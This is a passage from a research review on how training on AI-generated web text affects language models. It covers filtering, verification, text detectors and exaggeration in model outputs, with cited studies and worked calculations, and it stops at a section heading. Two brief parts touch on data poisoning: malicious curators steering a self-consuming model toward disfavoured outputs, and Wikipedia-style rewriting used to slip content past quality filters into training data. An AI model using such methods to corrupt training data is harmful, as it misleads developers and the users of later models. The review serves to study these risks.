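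AI text in a web crawl ranges from human drafts polished by AI to unchecked marketing copy, and resembles neither the best nor the worst of these mixtures. The controlled studies show that a moderate share of generated data need not harm a model, but they tested text made for training, so the same share of unselected web output could still be harmful.

### What rising scores rule out

Models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks, kept rising through September 2026. If generated data had caused a general loss of ability in leading models, we would expect these scores to have stalled or fallen.

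The scores do not rule out a smaller harm from generated data. Developers also used more computing power and better post-training over this period, which could have raised scores enough to hide it. Testing the theory would require comparing these models with the same models trained only on human data, and nobody outside the companies can do that. Most pretraining text was also still written by humans, so the rise in scores is weak evidence of how models would perform with a much larger share of generated text.

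Benchmarks are especially poor at detecting tail loss. In the worked example, a model that had lost everything beyond rank 10,000 would still answer more than 99% of queries correctly. Benchmark questions usually cover subjects that many people write about and can grade. A model could improve at mathematics and programming every few months while losing its command of a regional dialect, and the benchmark index would keep rising. Kang and colleagues found a small sign of such narrowing in their generated text, which used a slightly narrower range of words than the crawl.

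### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test needs a generator with no advantage in size or training data over the models it helps to train. Researchers could first train one from scratch on a fixed human corpus and use it to generate ordinary web pages. They would then train new models of the same size on the human corpus with generated pages mixed in at 0%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, using training budgets that span at least two orders of magnitude. In one version the generated pages would replace human ones. In the other they would be added to the full human corpus, so any harm could not come from having less human text.

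If generated pages carry a fixed error, the gap in loss between mixed and human-only models should level off above zero as the budget grows. Under the regression formula, the gap with 10% generated data should be about 100 times the gap with 1%. Researchers could therefore measure the gap at these larger shares and estimate it at one in 1,000, where it would be too small to observe directly. If the gap kept shrinking toward zero, the warning about tiny shares would not apply to language models of that size.

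The researchers would need to measure more than average loss. Before training the generator, they would insert invented facts into the human corpus, some in ten documents, some in 100 and some in 1,000. They would later test how many facts from each group every model had learned. If a model matched the human-only model on average loss but had learned fewer of the rarest facts, that would show harm that benchmark scores don't detect.

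The first stage needs only modest computing resources. At the speed that Kang and colleagues report, a model with a billion parameters takes about two weeks to train on 200 billion tokens using one eight-GPU machine. Checking the theory's predictions about model size requires repeating the test with much larger models, which would take far more compute.

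## Whether filtering repairs the loop or biases it

Developers rarely train on everything a model generates. They run the code, score the essays and discard whatever fails. This filtering could repair the loop by removing errors before the next model learns them. It could also bias the loop, because the kinds of output that pass most easily become more common in the training data.

Both effects follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the items in a dataset has some property, and a filter keeps a fraction $k_1$ of the items with the property and $k_0$ of those without it. The new share $s'$ is given by

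$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{k_1}{k_0}$$

A filter that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds that an answer is correct. The same calculation applies to other properties, such as a dialect or a cheerful tone, so one filter can triple the odds that an answer is correct while halving the odds that it is in a particular dialect.

### What an imperfect checker can recover

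Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for repair in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, and its answers were within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. The model could produce accurate answers much more often than it could identify them. When it generated 50 candidates by beam search, at least one was within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was that close in only 19.2%.

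They then trained new transformers from scratch on the first model's answers. Without a filter, even 10 million answers produced a worse model than the one that had generated them. When they kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

The filter did not have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues let a set proportion of wrong answers through, and new models began to outperform the generator once the filter removed a little under half of the wrong answers. By the formula above, only about a third of the answers in that training set were right. Wrong eigenvalues can still be close to the true ones, which may be why such a poor training set was useful.

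Their theory covers a simpler task, in which each example has one of two labels and the generator gets a fraction $p$ of them wrong. After filtering, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones if $(1-p)k_1>pk_0$, which is the same as

$$p<p_*=\frac{1}{1+k_0/k_1}$$

They prove that, with unlimited data, a model trained on the surviving labels becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and perfectly wrong above it. The filter that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones therefore works with a generator that is wrong up to 75% of the time, compared with 50% without a filter.

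Results with finite data were less clear-cut. In a simulation with a weak checker, training on about 10,000 filtered examples produced a better model than training on more. In the eigenvalue experiment, the theory predicted that improvement would begin when $p_*$ equaled the generator's error rate, about 80%, but it began at around 65%. Feng and colleagues consider the two figures close. The threshold is probably more useful for ranking filters than for predicting exactly when one will succeed.

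A second experiment used news summarization, a task with no single correct answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. The model then summarized all the articles, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on. They measured quality by ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the human-written one.

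Training on the eighth of the generated summaries closest to the human ones produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. Choosing with Llama 3 was no better than choosing at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries by the same measure. Llama 2 was better than Llama 3 at selecting from Llama 2's own summaries, so a model that writes better summaries is evidently not always better at selecting them. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favored summaries that were easy to learn, and the new model also learned from the additional articles.

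The most successful filter in each experiment had access to the right answers, either computed eigenvalues or human summaries. These results therefore show that a filter can bring outside information into the loop, but they don't show that a model can improve without it.

### Where repeated checking leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this process over many rounds in linear regression. Their checker has its own estimate $\theta_c$ of the true relationship and accepts an example if its label is close enough to the prediction from $\theta_c$. In a single round, filtering reduces the random error in the next model but can add the checker's bias. Over many rounds, with enough data, the model converges to $\theta_c$. Making the checker stricter speeds up convergence but does not change the value the model converges to.

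Suppose the truth is 0, the checker's estimate is 0.5, and each round moves the model a fifth of the way toward that estimate. Ignoring sampling noise, the model's distance from the truth changes as follows.

| Model's starting point | Error at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
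| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The first model almost exactly matches the truth before moving on to the checker's estimate. A developer who stopped after five rounds would report a large improvement, but one who continued would eventually lose about half of it. The third model started out better than its checker, so every round made it worse.

Yi and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 human images and a checker on up to 60,000. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images that the checker rated most realistic. With the strongest checker, FID fell quickly and then leveled off, reaching 21.2 at best, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. With weaker checkers, image quality plateaued early or got worse. The generator thus gained most of the benefit of the larger human collection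 through the checker's choices alone, without being trained on that collection directly.

They also ran 15 rounds of news summarization with a small language model, keeping the one-eighth of its summaries that were closest to the human ones. Scores rose and then leveled off, while without filtering they fluctuated around the starting level.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance first improved and then declined when a reward model filtered the generated data and the amount per round stayed constant. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier progress, though some of those runs also declined with very extensive fine-tuning.

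*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a filter to pull each new model back toward the truth, and claims that this works without increasing the sample size each round. But the proof assumes that the random error added in each round shrinks toward zero, which normally requires the sample size to grow. The filter also needs examples that a person or machine has already labeled good or bad.

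### Testing correctness and judging taste

In mathematics and programming, the checker's estimate can be very close to the truth. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and unit tests check whether the code gives the expected results. For mathematics, developers can compare the final answer with a known solution or, in geometry, use a program that checks each deduction. None of these standards comes from the model being checked, so the model and the checker are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

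Correctness tests still change the mix of content. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the developer keeps every correct solution, hard problems fall from half of the data to a tenth. The developer can prevent this by keeping the same number of solutions for each problem. Yi and colleagues did something similar by selecting images separately for each digit, because digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the data. Within each digit, the checker still rejected a disproportionate number of the harder-to-generate forms.

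Filtering solutions with unit tests neither removes verbal tics nor selects for them, unless the tics are related to correctness. If 20% of solutions open with a compliment, about 20% of the solutions that pass will too.

When a filter relies on a judge's taste, its choices can't be checked against a known solution. The model still moves toward whatever the judge prefers, but nobody can say how far that is from the truth. Verification in this case is the same as curation in the selection view.

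How far a trait moves then depends on the selection rule. Suppose the strength of some trait starts as a standard normal variable, the judge always prefers more of it, and each model copies its training data exactly. If the developer keeps the top tenth of outputs in each round, the weaker nine-tenths are always discarded, and the average strength rises to 1.75 standard deviations in the first round, 2.67 in the second and 3.37 in the third. If the developer instead accepts anything above a fixed level, set so that a tenth of the outputs pass in the first round, the average again rises to 1.75, but every output of the next model passes and the trait stops growing. A fixed standard can therefore bias the outputs without amplifying the trait in each round.

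### Quality filters that learned from models

The filters that developers apply to web text mostly measure something closer to taste. Many are small classifiers that score each page for quality, and models often helped define quality. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes two influential examples. DCLM's classifier learned to distinguish model-generated instruction data, which counted as good, from ordinary crawled pages. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 scored pages for educational value, and a classifier learned to predict those scores. Llama 3's developers used a similar filter based on scores from Llama 2.

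A classifier trained the first way could easily come to favor model-written text, since that was its example of quality. A classifier trained the second way learns a model's standard for educational writing. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a document in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough to pass the filter. The paper warns that someone could use this weakness to get their own message into training data.

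This is evidence of a bias toward a style, not necessarily toward model-generated text. A person who wrote in that style might get the same high score. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a model can rewrite a million pages in an encyclopedic style and few people write that way on a forum. To separate the two biases, one would have to compare scores for human and generated pages with the same subject and style.

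The consequences could be large. If a classifier kept 10% of human pages and 20% of generated ones, a crawl in which 24% of pages were generated would become a corpus in which 39% were. (These pass rates are invented for illustration.)

Lambert cites research in which models favored their own generations, so model judges used in post-training raise the same concern. If a model filters instruction data generated by its own family, the data could become more and more typical of that family, even if every example is a good answer.

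Filters that score items one at a time also can't detect a loss of variety. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated comments on YouTube videos with more than 2 million human ones from 2018 and 2019. The study used 35 language models and, in some versions, told each model which aspect of the video to discuss. The generated comments survived the kind of filtering that developers apply to pretraining data, but even the best combination of models did not match the diversity of the human comments. Similar comments can each deserve a high score, so a developer has to measure variety across the whole set.

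### Curators who attack or disagree

Human judges avoid some of these problems, but they may not share the interests of the people a model serves. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. Suppose a fraction $m$ of users are malicious and choose according to a reward $\tilde r$, while genuine users choose according to $r$. When each user chooses among many outputs, the average of $e^r$ changes in each round by

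$$(1-m)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]}+m\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The first term is the usual gain from selection. The second is negative if malicious users tend to choose what genuine users dislike, and it can outweigh the first. If the two groups' tastes are unrelated, the model still moves toward what genuine users want, but more slowly.

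Malicious users can overturn a weak preference much more easily than a strong one. Suppose genuine users choose the output with some feature in 60% of pairs where only one output has it, and malicious users never choose it. The feature becomes rarer once more than a sixth of users are malicious. If genuine users choose it 90% of the time, about 44% of users would have to be malicious.

In the image experiments, Wei and Zhang replaced users with a reward that ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with airplanes first and cars second. The attack reversed 20% of the pairwise preferences. When they picked the pairs to reverse at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of airplanes and cars, although results varied a lot between runs. When an algorithm picked the pairs that would do the most damage, the output was eventually mostly the least preferred classes, such as horses and ships.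 The attacker could learn genuine users' preferences and knew how many reversals would succeed, so a real attack would probably be less efficient.

Adding photographs moved the output toward the mix of classes in the photographs, not toward airplanes. Wei and Zhang count this as a failed defense because they want the model to match its users' preferences, but someone who wants to preserve the human distribution would consider it a success. They also warn that another defense, discarding unusual choices, could remove the genuine preferences of minority groups.

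Well-meant choices can also do harm when models train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* trained two image models together, one with a reward for warm colors and the other with a reward for cool ones. Each training set began as half photographs and half generated images selected for color. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images per round to the warm model's set, which raised the selected share to 60%.

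If at most 30% of the warm model's generated images came from the other model, the additional selection made its output warmer, as intended. In the setting with a larger share from the other model, the same change made its output less warm. Many of the additional images had been selected for cool colors, so a developer who counted them simply as "human-approved" would have missed the problem. (In this experiment, formulas based on hue stood in for the people.)

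The paper also shows that the effect can reverse even when the added data point in the right direction. Suppose users choose images that are one unit warmer but, incidentally, two units darker. Suppose also that a second model links the two traits, so that each unit of brightness in one round adds 0.8 units of warmth in the next, and the other way round. If $w$ is warmth and $b$ is brightness, the loop settles where

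$$w=1+0.8\,b,\qquad b=-2+0.8\,w$$

which gives $w\approx-1.7$ and $b\approx-3.3$. Users who consistently chose warmer images end up with colder ones. The numbers are invented. The paper's own numerical example has the same reversal, but with its numbers the loop would move away from the balance point instead of settling there. Nobody has yet measured how strongly commercial models are linked in this way.

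### What a detector removes along with generated text

Developers could also filter by origin, using a detector to remove generated pages. Suppose 24% of a million-page corpus is generated, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the August 2026 crawl, and the detector catches 90% of the generated pages but wrongly flags 2% of the human ones.

| Pages | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
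| Generated | 240,000 | 216,000 | 24,000 |
| Human | 760,000 | 15,200 | 744,800 |
| Generated share | 24% | | 3.1% |

This is an excellent trade for average content, but for rare content it depends on which human pages make up the 15,200. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used, for example, did much worse on pages that mixed English with another language, wrongly flagging 28.5% of the older ones. If a group that writes such pages accounted for 2% of the human pages in the example, and the detector flagged them at that rate, the group would lose more than a quarter of its pages. Everyone else would lose 1.5%, and the overall rate would still be 2%.

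Those writers could include people in immigrant communities and bilingual towns, language teachers, and translators. Their pages may be the only ones on some subjects, so the filter could cause the same tail loss it was meant to prevent.

He and Govindan found a different pattern in 20 websites from 2014 that their method had mistaken for generated ones. One hosted the Bible. Their detector, Binoculars, tends to flag predictable text, and models can predict passages they have memorized. Sites that republish scripture, old laws or classic literature could be at risk for the same reason. Other errors came from standard disclaimers left in the text of shopping pages, but losing those pages would matter much less. Writing by people using a second language might also be flagged more often if it relies on common phrases, but neither study grouped its errors by the writer's background.

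A stricter threshold wrongly flags less human writing but misses more generated text. On one benchmark cited by He and Govindan, lowering the false positive rate of the Binoculars detector from 5% to 1% raised the share of generated text it missed from 20% to 27%. On another, the share rose from 33% to 42%. Short texts are also harder to detect. In one dataset, the detector missed 4% of generated texts with 256 tokens and 20% of those with 128.

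Judging a site by many pages is much more accurate than judging it by one. With one page per site, He and Govindan's method wrongly flagged up to 0.7% of human sites and missed about 15% of generated ones in nearly all of their trials. With 15 pages, those rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. But only about 9% of the 1.3 million sites they sampled had 15 suitable pages. A developer would have to keep the other sites unchecked, judge them page by page, or drop them and lose most small sites.

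The errors on generated text are also systematic. Their method missed sites made with the newest models, so filtering a corpus with an old detector would reduce the amount of generated text but leave a disproportionate share from recent models.

### Telling repair from bias in a working pipeline

The filter's own score rises whether filtering repairs the loop or biases it, so the developer needs a measure that wasn't used to select the data. For code, this could be a new set of tests. For general text, it could be the loss on human documents from before 2022, reported separately for rare subjects and dialects.

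The basic test compares two models trained on equal amounts of data from the same pool, one using filtered data and the other a random sample. If the filter repairs the data, the model trained on filtered data should do better on the independent measure without doing worse on the rare groups. The comparison should run for several rounds, because the first model in the regression example looked best after five rounds and then got worse.

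The test would be more informative with two chains of models that start from the same point, each filtered by a different judge. If the judges mainly detect real errors, both chains should improve on the independent measure and remain similar. If the judges mainly favor outputs that fit their own biases, each chain's scores from its own judge should keep rising while the two chains drift apart in style or subject matter.

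Developers can test the filter before training anything. Experts could label a few hundred outputs as right or wrong to estimate how often the filter keeps each kind, which gives the threshold $p_*$ of Feng and colleagues. Running the filter on matched human and generated pages would show whether it favors either, and developers should break down the results by language, subject and length. Reading the pre-2022 pages that the filter rejects would show whose writing it removes.

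## Where exaggeration and caricature come from

Users, raters and filters can strengthen a trait by favoring outputs that have it. But a model might also exaggerate without such a preference, because of what it learned in pretraining and how it generates text. In that case, developers could remove all preference data from training and still get caricature.

### Imitating real users

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) studied caricature in simulated people. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated replies on X with those of the people being imitated. The study took 1,186 users who had replied to political tweets from a public dataset of 21 million interactions about the 2024 U.S. presidential election. Six models, a large and a small one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, then replied to the same tweets in those users'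 place.

The prompt gave only a number for the user's political leaning in one condition, and the user's name, bio and 30 past tweets in the other. A classifier labeled each reply pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. The table compares the real replies with those of the largest DeepSeek model.

| | Real users | DeepSeek, given only a leaning | DeepSeek, given past tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
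| Neutral replies | 48% | 54% | 8% |
| Pro-Democratic replies | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Pro-Republican replies | 32% | 31% | 29% |
| Pro-Democratic replies with an emoji | 13% | 39% | 66% |
| Pro-Democratic replies with a hashtag | 4% | 83% | 71% |

Seeing users' past tweets made DeepSeek's replies more partisan. When it imitated Republicans, its replies matched their leaning 45% of the time without past tweets and 95% of the time with them. The second figure is probably unrealistically high, because the study counts someone whose tweets are 70% neutral and 30% pro-Republican as a Republican. When DeepSeek imitated neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% without past tweets to 13% with them. The large Google model stayed closer to the real users, with 36% neutral replies overall when it saw past tweets, so this degree of exaggeration is not inevitable.

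Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. In DeepSeek's totals, however, neutral replies fell and pro-Democratic replies rose by nearly as much. The totals don't show which users the model was imitating, so they don't rule out that conclusion.

About 5% of the real replies were toxic, according to an automated score. Models given only a user's leaning rarely wrote toxic replies, but the Google models exceeded the human rate when given the user's past tweets. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a model matched the user's usual level, its reply would be more toxic than all 30 tweets only about 3% of the time. The small Google model's replies often exceeded all 30, and nearly all the models' replies tended to rank above the middle. Nudo and colleagues didn't rank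 the users' own replies, which might also rank high if people are ruder when they answer someone.

The experiment doesn't show whether training or the prompts caused the exaggeration. The paper attributes it to training, in which slogans and party labels are good predictors of the surrounding text, but Nudo and colleagues did not vary the training. They rule out the prompts as the cause, but their two prompts produced very different results. Both prompts asked for a reply "according to your profile", which encourages a model to display the profile, and the past tweets were all about the election. The models had probably also been through preference training, so the study can't show whether exaggeration requires it.

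### How typical features add up to an extreme output

A model can exaggerate common features by favoring probable choices when it generates text. Suppose a kind of text has ten independent features, each present in 70% of human examples. The average human text has seven of them, and fewer than 3% have all ten. A model that always takes the more probable option puts all ten in every text. Each choice is typical, but the combination is rare in human texts. The average rises from seven to ten, and the variation disappears.

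The effect is weaker at milder settings. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, each feature appears in 84% of texts, the average text has 8.4 of them, and 19% of texts have all ten.

The same rule makes rare features rarer, so at that temperature a feature present in 4% of texts would fall below 0.2%. Favoring probable choices therefore can't turn the users' hashtag rate of 4% into DeepSeek's 71% or 83%. Hashtags must already have been common in the model's distribution for partisan replies. This could happen if the model learned them as signs of a party. A hashtag can be rare overall but far more common among one party's supporters, so a model imitating a Democrat or a Republican may overuse it.

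The details fit this explanation. DeepSeek used well-known markers much more often than real users did: the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #KamalaHarris2024 up to 10 or 15 times as often. It used some less standard, more individual hashtags, such as #OldManTrump, slightly less often than people did.

A single reply may not reveal this narrowing. In small samples, the models' partisan replies had a more varied vocabulary than those written by people. In larger samples, they became more repetitive than human text because the models kept reusing the same words.

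### Rewriting by a fixed model

A bias too small to notice in one output could grow if a model keeps rewriting its own text. The weights stay fixed during this rewriting, unlike in Roe and colleagues' retraining experiments, so the text changes through repeated generation with the preferences the model has already learned.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human texts through chains of 50 model calls. Each call received only the previous output and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. They tested six models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and ran every combination of text, instruction and model five times.

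| Property | Change along the chains |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Fell quickly to near zero |
| Positivity | Changed little with rephrasing, but tended to settle higher with the other two instructions |
| Difficulty, in years of schooling needed | Could survive one step almost unchanged, then change greatly over many |
| Length | Fell on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and rose with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral |

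A single output often predicted the rest of the chain poorly. When instructed to take inspiration, Mistral 7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B after one step but much more toxic after nine.

For each model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

$$x_{50}=a+s\,x_0,\qquad x^*=\frac{a}{1-s}$$

The value $x^*$ is the attractor, where the line predicts no change, and the strength of the attraction is $1-|s|$. For example, if $a=0.4$ and $s=0.2$, a text with a positivity of −0.5 ends at 0.3, one at 0.5 stays there, and one at 0.9 ends at 0.58. The attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. A single attractor is sometimes too simple, since positivity split into two groups with the Llama 3 models.

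In the one model tested, raising the temperature strengthened the attraction when the model rephrased text or took inspiration from it. If favoring probable words were the only cause, a higher temperature should have weakened the attraction. Perez and colleagues suggest that more randomness makes the output depend less on the original text.

An attractor can make a trait both more extreme and more uniform. Suppose the trait has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in human texts, the attractor is at 2, and each rewrite moves a text 40% of the way there. Ignoring randomness, the trait changes as follows.

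| Rewrites | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.08 |

After five rewrites, nearly all the texts are close to a level that only about 3% of the originals exceeded. If the attractor were at 0, the texts would become just as uniform but not exaggerated.

Preference training can produce the same pattern. If raters most prefer a strength of 2 and the reward is $-(x-2)^2/2$, RLHF with $\beta=0.5$ gives a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.58. We therefore can't infer the cause from a rising mean and a shrinking spread.

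Models do not exaggerate every trait. The rewriting chains removed toxicity from hostile texts, whereas the Google models exaggerated the toxicity of the users they imitated. In the chains, the models' own tendencies gradually replaced the properties of the original text, while the prompt in the imitation task kept the user's most conspicuous habits in the model's context.

Tighter instructions can produce repetition without exaggeration. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. When the models always chose the most probable token, their outputs usually fell into short loops. Qwen2.5, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences. Switching between two models or two prompts did not stop sentences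 from recurring.

Geng and colleagues also explain why a chain can gain or lose variety. Variety cannot fall if, for every sentence, the probabilities of reaching it in one step from each possible sentence add up to one, because rewriting then favors no sentence as a destination. Language models may not meet this condition. Some sentences are likely rewrites of many others, so variety can fall, but it can also grow when a chain starts from one sentence with many possible paraphrases.

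Repeated revision can also settle on a result people might welcome. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each. At temperature 0, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. On average, an abstract stopped changing after 2.6 revisions. At the default temperature, the edits shrank by about 60% with each revision until only small changes to wording and punctuation remained.

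A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged ten of the abstracts and preferred the final version every time, with no loss of technical meaning. A model judge may share GPT-5.5's preferences, so this is weak evidence that human readers would agree. Wu and colleagues compared versions of the same abstract, so their results show that revision stops but not whether different abstracts become more alike.

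### Loops through search results and captions

In Druck and Smith's retrieval loops, a single article written from the model's own answer could be enough to narrow its later answers. When one such article replaced one of the original references, the share of questions for which every response named the same things, such as the same products or streamers, rose from 3% to 22.8%. Replacing all the references raised the share only to 28.7%. The answers did not converge without self-written articles.

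In this setup, models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-generated references and 7.4% for human-written ones. Among references of similar quality, the ratio was still almost three to one. Druck and Smith couldn't determine whether the models favored the content or the style of their own articles.

A model's choice of references therefore acts as a selection step, even without any human preference. The effect was mainly a loss of variety. A consistent exaggeration would have favored the same names in every run, but the surviving names differed. Some names became much more prominent, such as the streamer xQc, who went from half of the answers to all of them in one run, while the game *Half-Life* went from all to none in another.

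Loops between images and captions lose variety in a more predictable direction. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports a study by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau in which an image generator produced a picture, a captioning model described it, and the description became the next prompt. Regardless of the starting prompt and the amount of randomness, the loop soon produced familiar scenes such as atmospheric cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes.

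Such loops lose information because a caption omits most of a picture's details, so the generator has to invent them. If it fills the gaps with its usual choices, the next caption describes those choices as if they had been part of the request. After a few steps, little of the original prompt may remain. In an example from *Learning How To Ask* (2024), the prompt was "a happy day", and the images went from a wedding photo shoot to a generic garden walk, though all of them still fitted the prompt. Loops that began with an image stayed closer to their starting point, which the paper attributes to the greater detail in an image.

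*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that consecutive images in such a loop became very similar from about the second step. That suggests the loop converges quickly, though a series of small changes can also add up to a large drift.

Stock imagery can appear without recursive training. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) tests how image models depict abstract concepts. When GPT-Image-2 drew marriage three times, wedding rings and hearts kept recurring. For freedom, it relied on open arms or released birds. Other models drew the same concepts differently, so these symbols reflect GPT-Image-2's tendencies rather than the only way to depict the concepts.

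### Before and after tuning

A model with fixed weights may still have preferences from earlier training. Testing whether the drift depends on these preferences requires comparing a base model with its tuned version.

Perez and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. The base models had attractors too, and tuning barely changed the levels of toxicity and positivity that texts moved toward. Tuning did strengthen the pull toward low toxicity, and it made texts settle at a shorter length and a higher difficulty. So chains in these two models can drift toward a particular level without preference tuning. But base models may still reflect human preferences. Perez and colleagues suggest that the selection of pretraining data may already have favored inoffensive text, and recent web crawls also contain the output of tuned models.

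*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning made models worse at imitating real people. Nine models wrote replies in the style of users on X, Reddit and Bluesky, and a classifier tried to distinguish these from real replies. The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect. But with the standard prompts, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model, so text can sound unlike people even without preference tuning.

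Toxicity was among the most useful clues for detecting generated replies on all three platforms, and positive emotion, affection and optimism also differed on several. However, a reply can stand out because it is too hostile or too polite. The results show that tuned models were less like people, but not that they exaggerated people's traits.

Research on variety points more specifically to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of answers and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, all the tuned model's answers had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow output. Some models' output was more varied than the human text it was meant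 to match, and fine-tuning could correct either too much or too little variety.

The loss of variety can be severe. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked tuned models to choose among options that should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls gave the same option. In some cases the top option was over a million times as likely as an alternative, and doubling the temperature would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely. The paper attributes this to post-training that teaches models to follow instructions, but doesn't single out preference data.

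The models in that paper could still describe the distributions they failed to sample from. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and coauthors, uses this ability by asking a model to write out the possible answers with their probabilities. Variety can therefore remain in a tuned model, whereas it is lost when rare content disappears from the training data. Tuning may only have made it hard to reach through ordinary prompts.

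Zhang and coauthors also suggest why preference training narrows output. They found that raters tend to favor answers that a base model considers more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this taste for the familiar adds $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward $r_0(y)$ that an answer would otherwise earn. The best attainable model under RLHF is then

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_0(y)/\beta}$$

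If $\alpha=\beta$, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. In the ten-feature example, each feature again rises from 70% to 84%. Better reward models and more ratings don't solve the problem, because the raters really do have this taste and a more accurate reward model captures it better.

In this case exaggeration does depend on a preference signal, although nobody prefers the exaggerated feature. Raters, like filters that score items one at a time, can miss a loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from generative AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

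A preference for familiar text, like a low sampling temperature, can strengthen a habit that already dominates a model's output, but it can't by itself make a rare one common. A rare mannerism must spread for some other reason, for instance because raters like it or because it accompanies something they like.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

The evidence so far suggests that generation alone can move a trait away from human text, and that preference training is the more likely cause of much of the narrowing. No study described here measures how much each one exaggerates the same trait in the same model. To measure this, researchers could start from a base model trained only on text from before 2022, which contains almost no output from tuned models, and compare five versions of it.

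| Version | Further training | What exaggeration would point to |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; the prompt contains sample replies | Pretraining and generation |
| B | Supervised fine-tuning on human replies | Supervised fine-tuning, if B exaggerates more than A |
| C | B, then DPO with the preferred answers chosen at random | The DPO procedure itself, if C exaggerates more than B |
| D | B, then DPO on human choices | Raters' preferences, if D exaggerates more than C |
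| E | Like D, but only with pairs that the base model finds equally probable | Preferences other than a taste for the familiar, if E exaggerates more than C |

All five would answer the same tweets as the real users in the study by Nudo and colleagues. They would sample at a temperature of 1, so the settings would not favor probable words. The researchers would also have to vary the prompt, because an instruction to follow a profile may itself encourage caricature.

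They would compare the mean and spread of each trait with those in the users' real replies. If version A already overused hashtags, preference data could not be the original cause. If D narrowed the output much more than E, the likely reason would be raters' preference for familiar text. They could then have each version rewrite its own replies ten times to see whether a small difference in single outputs grows with repetition.

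Olmo 3 would be a convenient starting point because its training data are public, but the researchers would first have to replace any generated text in the data.

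## What successive deployed models show

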